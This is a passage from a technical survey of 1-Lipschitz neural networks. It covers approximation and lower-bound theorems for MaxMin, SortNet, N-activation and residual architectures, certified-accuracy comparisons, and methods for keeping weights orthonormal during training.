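weights and biases can approximate such a function with error at most a constant times ε. All hidden matrices have absolute row sums of at most one. For α ≥ 1, the sum in the output row can also stay below a constant that does not depend on ε, so the network's Lipschitz constant does not grow as the approximation improves.

For q = 4 inputs and smoothness α = 2, the number of parameters grows as ε⁻², so halving the error requires four times as many. With α = 1 it grows as ε⁻⁴, and halving the error requires sixteen times as many. The theorem also restricts the network's shape. When α = 2, both the width and the depth can grow as ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001, this gives a width and depth of about 100 each and about a million parameters, before multiplying by constants that the theorem does not specify. With α = 1, the corresponding parameter count would be 10¹².

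The construction approximates the function near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial. To multiply two numbers, it uses

uv = (|u + v|/2)² − (|u − v|/2)²,

and approximates the squares by piecewise linear functions. Small bumps then restrict each polynomial to the neighbourhood of its grid point. The difficulty is the height of the bumps. Under the norm limit, a bump of width h can rise only to a height of about h.

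González-Sanz and colleagues therefore start with a coarse grid and add corrections on grids of spacing h = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For a function of smoothness α, the correction at spacing h has height about h^α, so the output row has to multiply the bumps by about h^(α−1). For α = 2, these factors are 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, which add up to at most 2 however fine the grid. For α = 1, every factor is 1 and the sum grows with each level. A different network, whose width is fixed and whose depth is ε^(−q), avoids this growth. Tents can achieve the same rate if the network computes them one after another and keeps a running maximum. For α below 1, the output row has to grow because functions such as √x have unlimited slope.

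The Lipschitz bound is a constant that need not be 1. If the target is 1-Lipschitz and the network has Lipschitz constant C, the certified radius is C times smaller than the target's slope would allow. The result gives more information about size than Theorem 3 does, but less about how fully a network can use its Lipschitz budget.

No network of this kind can be much smaller and reach the same accuracy. At resolution ε, the class of smooth functions contains about exp(ε^(−q/α)) distinguishable functions. A network with S parameters can produce only about exp(S·log(1/ε)) of them, because rounding each parameter slightly barely changes the network's output. So S must be at least about ε^(−q/α)/log(1/ε), which matches the size of the construction up to the logarithmic factor.

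The depth must also grow as ε shrinks. González-Sanz and colleagues consider increasingly fast sine waves of slope at most one and measure the total change in slope along the line. Huster and colleagues used the same quantity to show a limitation of ReLU networks, where no layer can increase it beyond a fixed bound. A MaxMin layer can at most double it. Approximating a wave of height comparable to ε requires a total change of order 1/ε, and so a depth of at least about log₂(1/ε) if the output row stays bounded.

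This work was motivated by flow matching, which generates samples by moving random points along a learned velocity field. An error in the velocity displaces a point, so later steps start from the wrong place, and the total error can grow exponentially with the field's Lipschitz constant. A bound on this constant that holds for networks of every size prevents this. For ordinary regression from n noisy examples, González-Sanz and colleagues show that the average squared error falls as n^(−2α/(2α+q)) up to logarithmic factors, the best rate any method can guarantee. For q = 4 and α = 2 this is n^(−1/2), so a hundred times as much data reduces the squared error tenfold. The result assumes that training finds the best network in the class.

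None of these rates explains the performance of 1-Lipschitz networks on photographs. With 3,072 inputs and α = 2, an error of 0.1 would require on the order of 10¹⁵³⁶ parameters. Any explanation has to use structure in the images or in the function. González-Sanz and colleagues outline one possible structure. If the function is composed of steps that each depend on only a few variables, the number of variables per step would replace q in the rate.

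### The lower bound for order statistics

The upper bounds all depend on maxima and minima, which networks with elementwise activations cannot replace under the maximum-norm limit. The error of 1/4 for the larger of two numbers, mentioned earlier, is the smallest case of a theorem by Zhang and colleagues about order statistics, the k-th largest of d numbers. On inputs between 0 and 1, any such network has an error of at least

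1/2 − 1/(2d)

somewhere. For ten inputs this is 0.45. A network that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 0.5, so all the computation gains almost nothing.

For the maximum, a short argument gives this bound. We compare the all-zeros input with the d inputs that have a single 1. For each unit in the network, we add up the absolute changes in its value when each of these d inputs in turn replaces the all-zeros input.

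1. For an input coordinate the total is 1, since only one of the d inputs changes it.

2. A linear layer cannot increase the largest total, because the absolute weights in each row sum to at most one.

3. A 1-Lipschitz activation on a single value cannot increase any of the changes.

4. The output's total is therefore at most 1, and for at least one of the d inputs the output changes by at most 1/d. The true maximum changes from 0 to 1. The network must be wrong by at least half the difference, (1 − 1/d)/2, at one of the two inputs.

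Step 3 does not hold for MaxMin. The larger of two values can change when either does, so its total can be the sum of their totals. Each sorting layer can therefore double the total. Reaching a total of d takes log₂ d doublings, so MaxMin networks need about that many layers to compute the maximum.

The theorem has a counterpart for classification. Any two distinct binary vectors are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so a suitable 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify a radius of 1/2 for all of them. For any nonconstant rule that depends only on the number of ones, such as "at least one coordinate is 1", Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which a network with elementwise activations cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) for every point. For MNIST images, which have d = 784 pixels, this limit is about 0.0006. They suggest that this explains why such networks perform poorly on MNIST,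 where nearly all pixels are black or white. The explanation is plausible, but the bound applies to a dataset chosen to be difficult, and recognising a digit does not depend on single pixels as these rules can.

### SortNet

The lower bounds led Zhang and colleagues to a design that gives every unit access to all the order statistics of the previous layer. In SortNet, the k-th unit of a layer computes

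wₖᵀ sort(σ(x + bₖ)), with the absolute entries of wₖ summing to at most one,

where x is the output of the previous layer and σ is a 1-Lipschitz activation such as the absolute value. Every unit has its own bias vector bₖ, so each can sort the same values in a different order. In a GroupSort network, all units of the next layer share one sorted list.

The design includes the earlier ℓ∞-distance networks, built by Zhang and several of the same colleagues, as a special case. If σ is the absolute value and wₖ selects only the largest entry, the unit computes the distance from x to the point −bₖ in the maximum norm. The graph of this distance is an upside-down tent, and one layer can compute the tents for all points on a grid. A second layer can find the smallest of these values, which corresponds to the highest tent when they are turned upright, because the distance from its input to a point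 with very large equal coordinates depends only on the input's smallest coordinate. Two layers are thus enough for universal approximation in the maximum norm, although the first may need an enormous number of units.

SortNet also uses the lower-ranked values, with weights that decrease geometrically by a factor ρ. Setting ρ = 0 leaves only the largest value. During training, the random masking described earlier replaces the sort. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that values of ρ above zero gave much higher certified accuracy than ρ = 0 with the same training method.

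The table gives certified accuracy in per cent from their 2022 comparison, with the radius measured in the maximum norm. Interval bound propagation and COLT both certify ordinary networks. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of possible values through the layers, while COLT solves an optimisation problem for each image.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
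|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin network | 79.0 | 2.0 | not given | not given |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 97.95 | 93.20 | 54.12 | 40.06 |
| SortNet | 98.14 | 93.40 | 56.67 | 40.39 |
| Interval bound propagation | 97.95 | 93.10 | 52.85 | 34.97 |
| COLT | 97.1 | 85.7 | 60.5 | 27.5 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the MaxMin network's collapse at radius 0.3 to its small depth. This explanation fits their theorem, but the networks were also trained differently, and Cohen and colleagues blamed optimisation for their own disappointing results with sorting networks on MNIST. SortNet's advantage over the ℓ∞-distance network, which already had enough expressive power, is much smaller, at most 0.33 percentage points in three of the four columns and 2.55 in the other.

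Even in 2022, SortNet certified about four percentage points fewer CIFAR-10 images than COLT at radius 2/255, but its certification took 8 seconds, compared with on the order of 100,000 for COLT. On a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, a larger SortNet followed by a small ordinary network certified 9.54% of images at radius 1/255, up from 8.73% for the best earlier method, though its clean accuracy was only 14.79%.

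## What is known when layers are limited in Euclidean norm

Most certified image classifiers limit the spectral norm of their layers, a case that the universality theorem of Anil and colleagues does not cover. Under this limit, MaxMin networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well on a bounded region, but they cannot exactly represent some simple functions of one variable.

### Where the stacking argument breaks

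Stacking the first weight matrices of two networks, as in the proof for the maximum-norm limit, can raise the spectral norm above 1. For example, if both networks start by multiplying a single input by 1, the stacked matrix is the column (1, 1)ᵀ, whose spectral norm is √2. Dividing the column by √2 brings the norm back to 1, but the combined network then has a slope of at most 0.71.

The loss of slope grows with the number of functions combined. The network of eleven tents described earlier first computes 22 lines from one input, so its first matrix has spectral norm √22 ≈ 4.7. Rescaling reduces the slope of the tents from 1 to 0.21.

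Copying the input reduces the slope, but taking a maximum does not. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are separate inputs, a MaxMin network can sort the first two, then sort the larger of them with the third, and output the largest at full slope. The construction fails because both networks need the same x, so x has to be copied.

### The open question and its answer

In 2019, Anil and colleagues found no Lipschitz function in their experiments that spectrally limited GroupSort networks failed to approximate, but they left the question of universality open. In 2022, Neumayer and colleagues called the corresponding question for learned activations "very challenging". In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that the transfer to the Euclidean setting is "not immediate" and that they still knew of no result for functions with several outputs.

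Goujon proved in 2026 that plain ReLU networks with any number of outputs are universal under the spectral-norm limit, which settles both points. MaxMin networks are therefore universal too, because they can reproduce ReLU by pairing each value with a constant zero. Adding rows of zeros to the weight matrices supplies the constants, and adding columns of zeros discards the second output of each pair. Neither changes the spectral norms. The MaxMin network needs at most twice the width of the ReLU network.

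Many classifiers go further and require orthonormal weights, but this does not change the answer. A layer that multiplies x by 0.6 can instead multiply the pair (x, 0) by the orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). This gives (0.6x, 0.8x), and the last layer of the network discards 0.8x. Any matrix with a spectral norm of at most one extends to a larger orthogonal matrix in this way, so a wider MaxMin network with orthonormal weights can compute the same function if its first layer pads the input with enough zeros.

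Under the spectral-norm limit, universal approximation does not require a gradient-norm-preserving activation, since ReLU is enough. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) state in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that such an activation is required, but their own networks use other weight limits, including the one in the theorem of Anil and colleagues. ReLU does fail under that limit, but preserving the gradient norm is not sufficient there either, because the absolute value preserves it and also fails.

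Goujon's theorem gives no useful limit on depth, so activations can still differ greatly in how large a network they need. They also differ in which functions they can compute exactly.

### A function that MaxMin cannot compute

Prach and Lampert studied a zigzag with two corners, which they call the N-function:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2,
N(x) = −x for −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2,
N(x) = x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

MaxMin networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most one provably cannot compute every 1-Lipschitz function on the whole real line. One function they cannot compute there rises to 1/2, falls to −1/2 and rises again, always with slope 1 or −1.

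The proof first writes each MaxMin as an orthogonal matrix, followed by an absolute value on some channels that leaves the others unchanged, followed by a second orthogonal matrix. Suppose such a network computes N.

1. N is not linear, so some absolute value must change the sign of its input. Take the first layer where this happens. Everything before it is linear, so the input to the absolute value is θ(x − x₀), with θ ≠ 0.

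2. Compare the points x₀ + δ/2 and x₀ − δ/2. Before the absolute value, this unit contributes θ²δ² to the squared distance between them. Afterwards it contributes nothing, because it has the same value at both points.

3. The squared distance was at most δ², so it is now at most (1 − θ²)δ². Later layers cannot increase it, and the two outputs differ by at most √(1 − θ²)·δ.

4. If δ is large enough for the two points to lie beyond the two corners, N differs by exactly δ − 2 between them. For very large δ, this exceeds √(1 − θ²)·δ, which is a contradiction.

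The same argument excludes every other activation with two linear pieces. Apart from constants, such an activation is a weighted sum of x and |x|, and if it is 1-Lipschitz, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one. For example, ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2. Networks built from identity channels and absolute values can therefore reproduce any such activation without exceeding the spectral-norm limit. The argument also excludes Householder activations, because each is MaxMin with a rotation before and after it.

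The N-function also shows that the lattice argument cannot be repaired by a cleverer way of stacking. It is the larger of two functions,

N(x) = max(1/2 − |x + 1/2|, x − 1),

and a MaxMin network can compute either of them exactly. The functions that MaxMin networks compute under the spectral-norm limit are thus not closed under taking maxima, which is the first condition of the lemma. Universality survives because that condition is sufficient but not necessary.

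### Exact and approximate representation on a bounded interval

Prach and Lampert's proof relies on points far from the origin. If θ is 0.1, for example, the contradiction appears only when the points are about 400 apart. Inputs to real networks are bounded, so the behavior on an interval matters.

On a short interval, two absolute values are enough:

N(x) = ||x + 1/2| − 1| − 1/2 for every x ≥ −3/2.

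By symmetry, a similar formula works for every x ≤ 3/2. But if the interval contains points on both sides of 3/2, no MaxMin network of any depth computes N exactly.

To see why, we can picture the interval as a straight strip of paper. Because the output has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, no layer may shorten any part of the strip, so the network can only move it rigidly and fold the space around it. The folds can bend the strip only at the two corners, since a bend anywhere else would bring nearby points closer together, and no later layer could separate them again. The strip must end up flat along a line, doubled back at both corners.

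Before the last corner closes, the arm at the other corner already lies flat against the middle piece, which has length 1. If that arm is longer than the middle piece, its end sticks out past the last corner, and the final fold puts an unwanted bend in it. The problem therefore arises when both arms are longer than 1.

An approximation can avoid this by closing both corners gradually. On the interval from −3 to 3, each arm has length 2.5. In the plane, eight folds are enough to bring both arms to within 5° of the middle piece, one on each side of it:

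| Fold | Arm moved | Angle of the mirror to the middle piece | Left arm afterwards | Right arm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 180° | 180° |
| 1 | left | 135° | 90° | 180° |
| 2 | right | 110° | 90° | 40° |
| 3 | left | 55° | 20° | 40° |
| 4 | right | 30° | 20° | 20° |
| 5 | left | 15° | 10° | 20° |
| 6 | right | 15° | 10° | 10° |
| 7 | left | 7.5° | 5° | 10° |
| 8 | right | 7.5° | 5° | 5° |

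At each step the mirror passes through the corner and does not cross the other arm. A MaxMin layer with two units performs one such fold, and a rotation and a bias position the mirror. The last layer outputs the position along the middle piece. The slope of the output is exact in the middle and cos 5° ≈ 0.996 on the arms, so the error is at most 2.5 × 0.0038, about 0.01. Two more folds halve both angles and divide the error by about four.

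Prach and Lampert had concluded from an experiment on this interval that MaxMin networks seem unable to approximate the N-function well. They trained networks with three linear layers of width 40 on 1,000 points for 1,000 epochs. To keep the spectral norms at or below one, they used AOL, which rescales the columns of each weight matrix. Networks with ReLU, MaxMin or absolute value activations were visibly wrong even on the training points. The experiment shows that a shallow MaxMin network has difficulty with a one-variable function with two corners, but it is weak evidence about deeper networks because the ones tested had only two layers of activations.

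### The N-activation

Prach and Lampert's remedy was to turn the N-function into an activation with two trainable thresholds. If θ₁ is the smaller of the two, the N-activation is

N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = x − 2θ₁ for x ≤ θ₁,
N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = −x for θ₁ ≤ x ≤ θ₂,
N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = x − 2θ₂ for x ≥ θ₂.

This activation has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its two thresholds, so it preserves the gradient's norm. With thresholds of −1/2 and 1/2, it is the N-function. With both thresholds at 0, it leaves its input unchanged. With thresholds of −100 and 0, it equals the absolute value for every input above −100.

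Networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that consists of finitely many linear pieces. For a function with k corners, the proof uses a network of width two with k + 5 linear layers and 3k/2 + 5 activations. Three of these activations can have a threshold of minus infinity, which makes them absolute values on the whole line.

The first case is an increasing function, such as one with slope 0.6 on some interval and slope 1 elsewhere. The network splits x into √0.8·x and √0.2·x, so the weight vector has Euclidean norm 1. An N-activation reverses the slope of the second value on the chosen interval, and the next layer multiplies the two values by the same weights and adds them. The resulting slope is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 outside the interval and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 inside it. Repeating this for each interval sets all the slopes.

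For functions that also decrease, the proof works backwards, simplifying the function in steps until it is increasing. Each step flips the part of the graph between the highest local maximum and the lowest local minimum to its right, which leaves a function with two fewer turning points. The flipped part covers heights that the new graph reaches nowhere else, so one N-activation applied to the new function can flip exactly that part back.

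The theorem covers only the case of a single input and a single output, so it doesn't show whether the result matters for photographs. Prach and Lampert compared MaxMin and the N-activation on three image datasets, using AOL, skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) and convex potential layers (CPL), which have a residual design. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radius 36/255, with MaxMin first and the N-activation second.

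| Dataset | AOL | CPL | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6, 60.7 | 62.2, 63.0 | 62.3, 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4, 30.6 | 31.1, 31.2 | 31.2, 30.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.8, 20.9 | 19.0, 19.3 | 17.2, 18.1 |

The N-activation does better in seven of nine comparisons, but the average gain is only 0.2 percentage points, and the differences range from −0.6 to 0.9. Prach and Lampert concluded that the expressiveness that MaxMin lacks is not that important in practice.

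The starting values of the thresholds had a larger effect than the choice of activation. AOL layers did best when half the channels started as the absolute value and the other half as the identity, which matches MaxMin up to a rotation. Starting every channel as the identity lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.7% to 51.2%, and random thresholds gave 56.8%. With CPL, starting from the identity did no harm, probably because those layers are already nonlinear. The thresholds also needed a lower learning rate than the weights.

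### Learned splines with three pieces

The N-activation is a special case of a linear spline, a continuous function made of straight pieces whose positions and slopes training can adjust. A year earlier, Neumayer and colleagues had proved that, on a bounded region, networks with three-piece 1-Lipschitz splines can approximate everything that networks with any other 1-Lipschitz elementwise activations can. The theorem holds for the spectral-norm limit, the maximum-norm limit and the corresponding limits for other p-norms.

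The proof replaces each activation by a chain of simpler ones:

1. On a bounded range, a piecewise linear function with slopes of at most one comes as close as desired to any 1-Lipschitz activation.

2. A function with many pieces splits into a chain of functions with at most three pieces each. Suppose, for instance, that a function reaches its highest value so far at some corner. One function can follow it up to that corner and then continue at slope 1, and a second function, applied to the result, can supply the rest.

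3. Each function in the chain becomes an extra activation layer, with the identity matrix as the weights in between.

The split in the second step is not always possible. If the function rises to its overall maximum, later falls to its overall minimum and then rises again, the proof flips the part between these two corners and uses the N-activation, a spline with slopes 1, −1 and 1, to flip it back. A spline with only two linear pieces would not be enough here, as Prach and Lampert's result confirms.

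The theorem compares only elementwise activations, so it does not cover MaxMin directly. Under the spectral-norm limit, however, a rotation turns MaxMin into an absolute value, which is a two-piece spline, so spline networks can compute everything that GroupSort networks can. Neumayer and colleagues knew of no result in the other direction. The N-function is now a counterexample to the converse for exact representation, but by Goujon's theorem GroupSort networks can approximate everything that spline networks compute. Under the maximum-norm limit, three-piece splines are still the best elementwise choice, but no elementwise activation is universal there.

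A general three-piece spline has six adjustable parameters to the N-activation's two and is harder to train. Prach and Lampert point out that training splines in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* required three different learning rates and additional loss terms.

### ReLU in a residual layer

Changing how the network uses ReLU can also remove its disadvantage. The networks in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* consist of residual layers of the form

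Φ(x) = x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. CPL uses the largest permitted value of τ.

The layer is 1-Lipschitz even though it adds two terms. Wherever Φ is differentiable, its Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1. The lower bound is at least −1, so the Jacobian does not increase the length of any vector.

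Let W be a single row wᵀ with w of length one, and let b = 0 and τ = 2. Then

Φ(x) = x − 2w·ReLU(wᵀx).

If wᵀx ≤ 0, ReLU gives zero and Φ(x) = x. If wᵀx > 0, ReLU passes its input on and

Φ(x) = x − 2w(wᵀx) = (I − 2wwᵀ)x,

which is the reflection of x across the hyperplane perpendicular to w. This is the Householder activation with v = −w. For w = (−1/√2, 1/√2) it is MaxMin. The input (0.5, 2), for example, gives wᵀx = 1.06, and subtracting 2 × 1.06 × w turns it into (2, 0.5).

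In a residual layer, an inactive ReLU unit still blocks the gradient through its own branch, but the direct path from x carries the whole gradient. When the unit is active, the two paths together reflect the gradient. The layer can therefore compute |x| exactly, so the failure of ReLU networks to do so is due to their plain feed-forward arrangement.

### Two universality theorems for residual networks

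*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* gives two theorems for functions with a single output on a closed and bounded set. The first concerns networks that map the input into a wider space with an affine map Qx + q, apply any number of residual layers, and take a weighted sum with a weight vector of Euclidean norm one. The 1-Lipschitz networks of this form can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

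The proof uses the same lemma as Anil and colleagues' proof. It runs two networks side by side, then sorts their results f(x) and g(x) with a one-unit residual layer, as in the MaxMin example. Stacking is still difficult because the two networks again need separate copies of the input. The theorem allows these copies by leaving the size of Q unlimited.

This weakens the result for certification. For the eleven tents, Q would have 22 rows of length one and a norm of 4.7. The function has slope 1, but a certifier that multiplies the layers' constants would get 4.7 and certify a radius 4.7 times too small. The paper suggests penalising steep gradients at random points during training, but this gives no guarantee elsewhere. In practice, designers limit the norm of Q to one, and the paper states that its theory does not cover that case. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the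 residual term is enough for expressivity, without mentioning this condition.

As described above, Goujon's theorem implies that MaxMin networks with orthogonal weights are universal if the first layer pads the input with zeros. Residual networks can carry out these MaxMin networks one step at a time, so they are universal too. Every orthogonal matrix is a product of reflections, and a residual layer with one unit performs a reflection on all inputs if a large bias keeps the unit active. Pairs of parallel reflections produce the necessary shifts, and MaxMin is also a one-unit residual layer. The first map only appends zeros, so it has norm one. The construction may need a great many layers.

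The paper's second theorem gives an explicit bound and shows that a fixed width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs. Three of the values are scratch space, and the other d hold a copy of the input. Affine maps between the residual layers can load new linear functions of the stored input into the scratch space, so the network does not have to compute all of them at the start.

The W-shaped curve

||x| − 1| = max(−x − 1, x − 1, min(x + 1, 1 − x))

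shows how this works. At x = 0.5, the network proceeds as follows, with the stored input in the last position:

1. It loads the two lines of the minimum, which gives (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). A residual layer sorts the first two values, which are already in order.

2. An affine map moves the minimum, 0.5, to the third position and loads the other two lines. This gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and sorting the first pair gives (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5).

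3. The next map places −0.5 and the saved 0.5 next to each other. Sorting them puts 0.5, the height of the curve, in the first position.

A function with a million pieces needs a deeper network but not a wider one. The theorem requires the spectral norms of the blocks in each block row of an affine map to sum to at most one, so each scratch value is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, as is the block that stores the copy. The whole vector can still change faster than the input because it contains several functions of the same x. The absolute output weights also sum to at most one, so the final output is 1-Lipschitz. This is another form of the mixed limit of Anil and colleagues, so the theorem gives a valid Euclidean certificate for a single score without limiting the spectral norm of every layer.

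### Functions with several outputs

The certified radius margin/√2 requires a classifier's whole vector of scores to be 1-Lipschitz. Approximating each score separately does not ensure this. For example, if ten scores all equal the same input coordinate, each score is 1-Lipschitz, but the vector of all ten has a Lipschitz constant of √10 ≈ 3.2.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* extends its first theorem to several outputs by running one network per output in parallel. The combined network can approximate any vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, but it need not be 1-Lipschitz. Closeness alone does not limit the slope, since a ripple of height 0.001 can be arbitrarily steep. If each output is known to be 1-Lipschitz, the smaller radius margin/2 still holds.

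Goujon's theorem avoids this loss because its networks limit every layer's spectral norm and can have any number of outputs. The conversions to MaxMin, to orthonormal weights and to residual layers with a norm-one first map also work with several outputs. The approximation question under the spectral-norm limit is therefore settled for vector-valued functions too. Prach and Lampert's exact representation theorem has no counterpart for several outputs, and neither theorem gives the network size needed for a ten-class image classifier.

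## Training a network that preserves gradient norm

A MaxMin network preserves the gradient's norm only if its linear layers preserve it too, and an ordinary training step does not keep their weights orthonormal. The designer therefore has to choose a norm and a method for enforcing the matching weight constraint throughout training, and place the activation between layers that also preserve the gradient's norm. The designer then initialises the weights, trains the network with a loss that rewards large margins, tightens the constraint, and stores the weights.

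### Choosing the norm

The weights should be orthonormal for Euclidean perturbations and satisfy the limit on absolute row sums for maximum-norm perturbations. After every update, Anil and colleagues enforce the row-sum limit by replacing each row with the nearest row that meets it. This projection reduces the absolute value of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, and keeps the signs. For example, (0.8, −0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.6, −0.4, 0). The printed algorithm omits the absolute values and signs, so it would return (0.85, 0, 0.15) for the same row.

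Networks with the maximum-norm limit seem harder to train. On MNIST, a MaxMin network with three layers of 1,024 units had a test error of 2.28% under this limit and 1.25% with orthonormal weights. The methods below are for the Euclidean norm.

### Why spectral normalisation is not enough

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. This enforces the 1-Lipschitz limit with little computation, but it also shrinks the other singular values, and the constraint does not raise them again. Suppose a layer has two singular values of 1 and a training step raises the first to 1.1. The division returns the first to 1 and lowers the second to 0.91. After ten such steps the second is 0.39, and a gradient along the corresponding direction loses 61% of its length.

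Li and colleagues found that spectral normalisation drove many of a convolutional layer's singular values to zero during training. In their larger CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 53.6% with spectral normalisation and 58.3% with orthogonal convolutions. When Anil and colleagues fitted cone-shaped functions, spectral normalisation was slower and less accurate, and the gap grew with the number of inputs.

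Clean accuracy may not reveal the problem, because a smaller slope can leave every prediction unchanged. On MNIST, the MaxMin network had a test error of 1.26% with spectral normalisation and 1.25% with orthonormal weights.

Weights can become nearly orthogonal without strict enforcement of orthogonality. Hu and colleagues report that AOL and CPL layers, which only limit the spectral norm, end up close to orthogonal after training. A loss that rewards margins probably favours large singular values, so how a method imposes the limit matters as well as the limit itself.

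Spectral normalisation can also leave a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. It usually estimates the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the true value from below. If it is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the product of the layers' true constants is about 1.22, and a certified radius computed with a constant of 1 can be 22% too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because it bounds the norm from above.

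### The Björck iteration

Anil and colleagues instead use a method that Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published in 1971. It moves every singular value towards one and converges to the nearest orthonormal matrix. Its first-order version repeats

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ(I + ½(I − AₖᵀAₖ)) = (3/2)Aₖ − (1/2)AₖAₖᵀAₖ.

The singular vectors stay the same, and each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, the values are

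0.5, 0.688, 0.869, 0.975, 0.999.

Singular values near one converge quickly, because each step reduces an error of e to about 1.5e². Small singular values take longer, because each step multiplies them by at most 1.5. A singular value that starts at 0.01 takes 14 steps to exceed 0.999, and one that starts at exactly zero never changes.

Large singular values can make the iteration diverge. For example, a singular value of 2.5 becomes −4.06 after one step, and later values grow in magnitude without limit. Scaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds one prevents this. Anil and colleagues give bounds for the scaling that take little compute, such as the largest absolute row sum times the square root of the number of rows. For a typical 1,000 by 1,000 orthogonal matrix, this bound is about 800, so dividing by it shrinks the singular values to about 0.00125. The iteration then needs about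 15 steps to bring them back to 0.5, so dividing by the spectral norm is a better start.

A slightly low estimate of the spectral norm is harmless here, because the absolute value of 1.5s − 0.5s³ never exceeds one for s between 0 and 2. For example, a single step turns a singular value of 1.01 into about 0.9998. For the same reason, stopping the iteration early does not break the 1-Lipschitz limit, but it leaves some singular values below one, which shrink the gradient.

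Training can therefore use few iterations. Anil and colleagues used two or three per forward pass and increased the number to 15 or more at the end. On a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, one iteration took 0.020 seconds, three took 0.059 and ten took 0.21. At that rate, 15 iterations would take about 0.3 seconds per layer at every training step.

In tests, a version that computes only the product of the orthonormal matrix and a given vector was about 54 times faster for three iterations but about 14 times slower for ten. The slowdown occurs because the number of multiplications grows as 3ᵏ for k iterations.

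In the pseudocode below, `V` is a layer's free parameter matrix and `W` is the weight matrix that the network uses.

```
orthonormalise(V, steps):
    A = V / spectral_norm_estimate(V)
    repeat steps times:
        A = 1.5*A - 0.5*A*transpose(A)*A
    return A

for each training batch:
    for each layer:  W = orthonormalise(V, 3)
    run the network with the matrices W and compute the loss
    backpropagate through orthonormalise, then update every V

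after training:
    for each layer:  W = orthonormalise(V, 15 or more), then store W
```

Because the gradient passes through the iteration, each update accounts for the constraint. Parseval networks, an earlier design, instead apply a weak version of the same correction after each update, with a factor β in place of 1/2. At the common setting β = 0.0003, raising a singular value from 0.5 to 0.999 takes about 12,000 steps, even if the training loss does not oppose the change. Anil and colleagues warn that early stopping can leave such a network far from orthonormal.

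### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is too large to orthogonalise directly, and the result would generally not be a convolution with a small kernel. Three constructions avoid both problems, and with any of them, MaxMin or a Householder activation can preserve the gradient's norm through the whole network.

Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) builds a convolution kernel from small steps. Each step splits the channel values at every position into two perpendicular parts, shifts one part by a pixel, and adds the parts back together. This preserves the input's length when the padding wraps around the image. Björck iterations keep the matrices that define the splits orthonormal.

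Li and colleagues found that orthogonal convolutions with 2-by-2 kernels and n channels form at least 2(n + 1)² disconnected sets. With 64 channels, that is at least 8,450 sets, and gradient descent cannot move between them. Doubling the number of channels lets BCOP represent all its n-channel kernels within one connected set, but quadruples the number of parameters. Even then, BCOP covers only some of the orthogonal convolutions.

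The Cayley transform turns a skew-symmetric matrix A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. For convolutions, the layer applies a Fourier transform to the image and the kernel, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. It then applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices and converts the result back into an image. This requires complex arithmetic and a matrix inverse for every frequency.

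Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, introduced the exponential construction described earlier. They make a kernel skew-symmetric by subtracting its flipped and transposed copy, and they bound the error from cutting off the exponential series. If J is the matrix of the skew-symmetric convolution, the error with k terms is at most

‖J‖ᵏ / k!.

With a norm of at most 1.8 and 12 terms of the exponential series, the bound on the truncation error is 2.415 × 10⁻⁶. With five terms it would be 0.16. The norm limit also prevents the exponential from rotating any direction by more than 1.8 radians, or about 103 degrees. This is another reason such a layer may be unable to absorb the rotation that converts a learned Householder angle into MaxMin.

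The original code applies the series to each input, which takes 11 convolutions in a row. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to compute the combined kernel once instead, but reports that the speed gain is limited in practice. For a 3-by-3 kernel and 12 terms, the combined kernel is 23 by 23, so applying it takes 529 multiplications per pair of channels at each output position, compared with 99 for the 11 small convolutions.

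Orthogonality no longer has to make training much slower. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that the default convolution in *Orthogonium*, their software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary one when training on ImageNet with batches of 256 images. This convolution is a generalisation of BCOP.

### Updates on the orthogonal manifold

LipNeXt has no free matrix V. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and each update multiplies a matrix X by another orthogonal matrix:

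X ← X·exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric and small.

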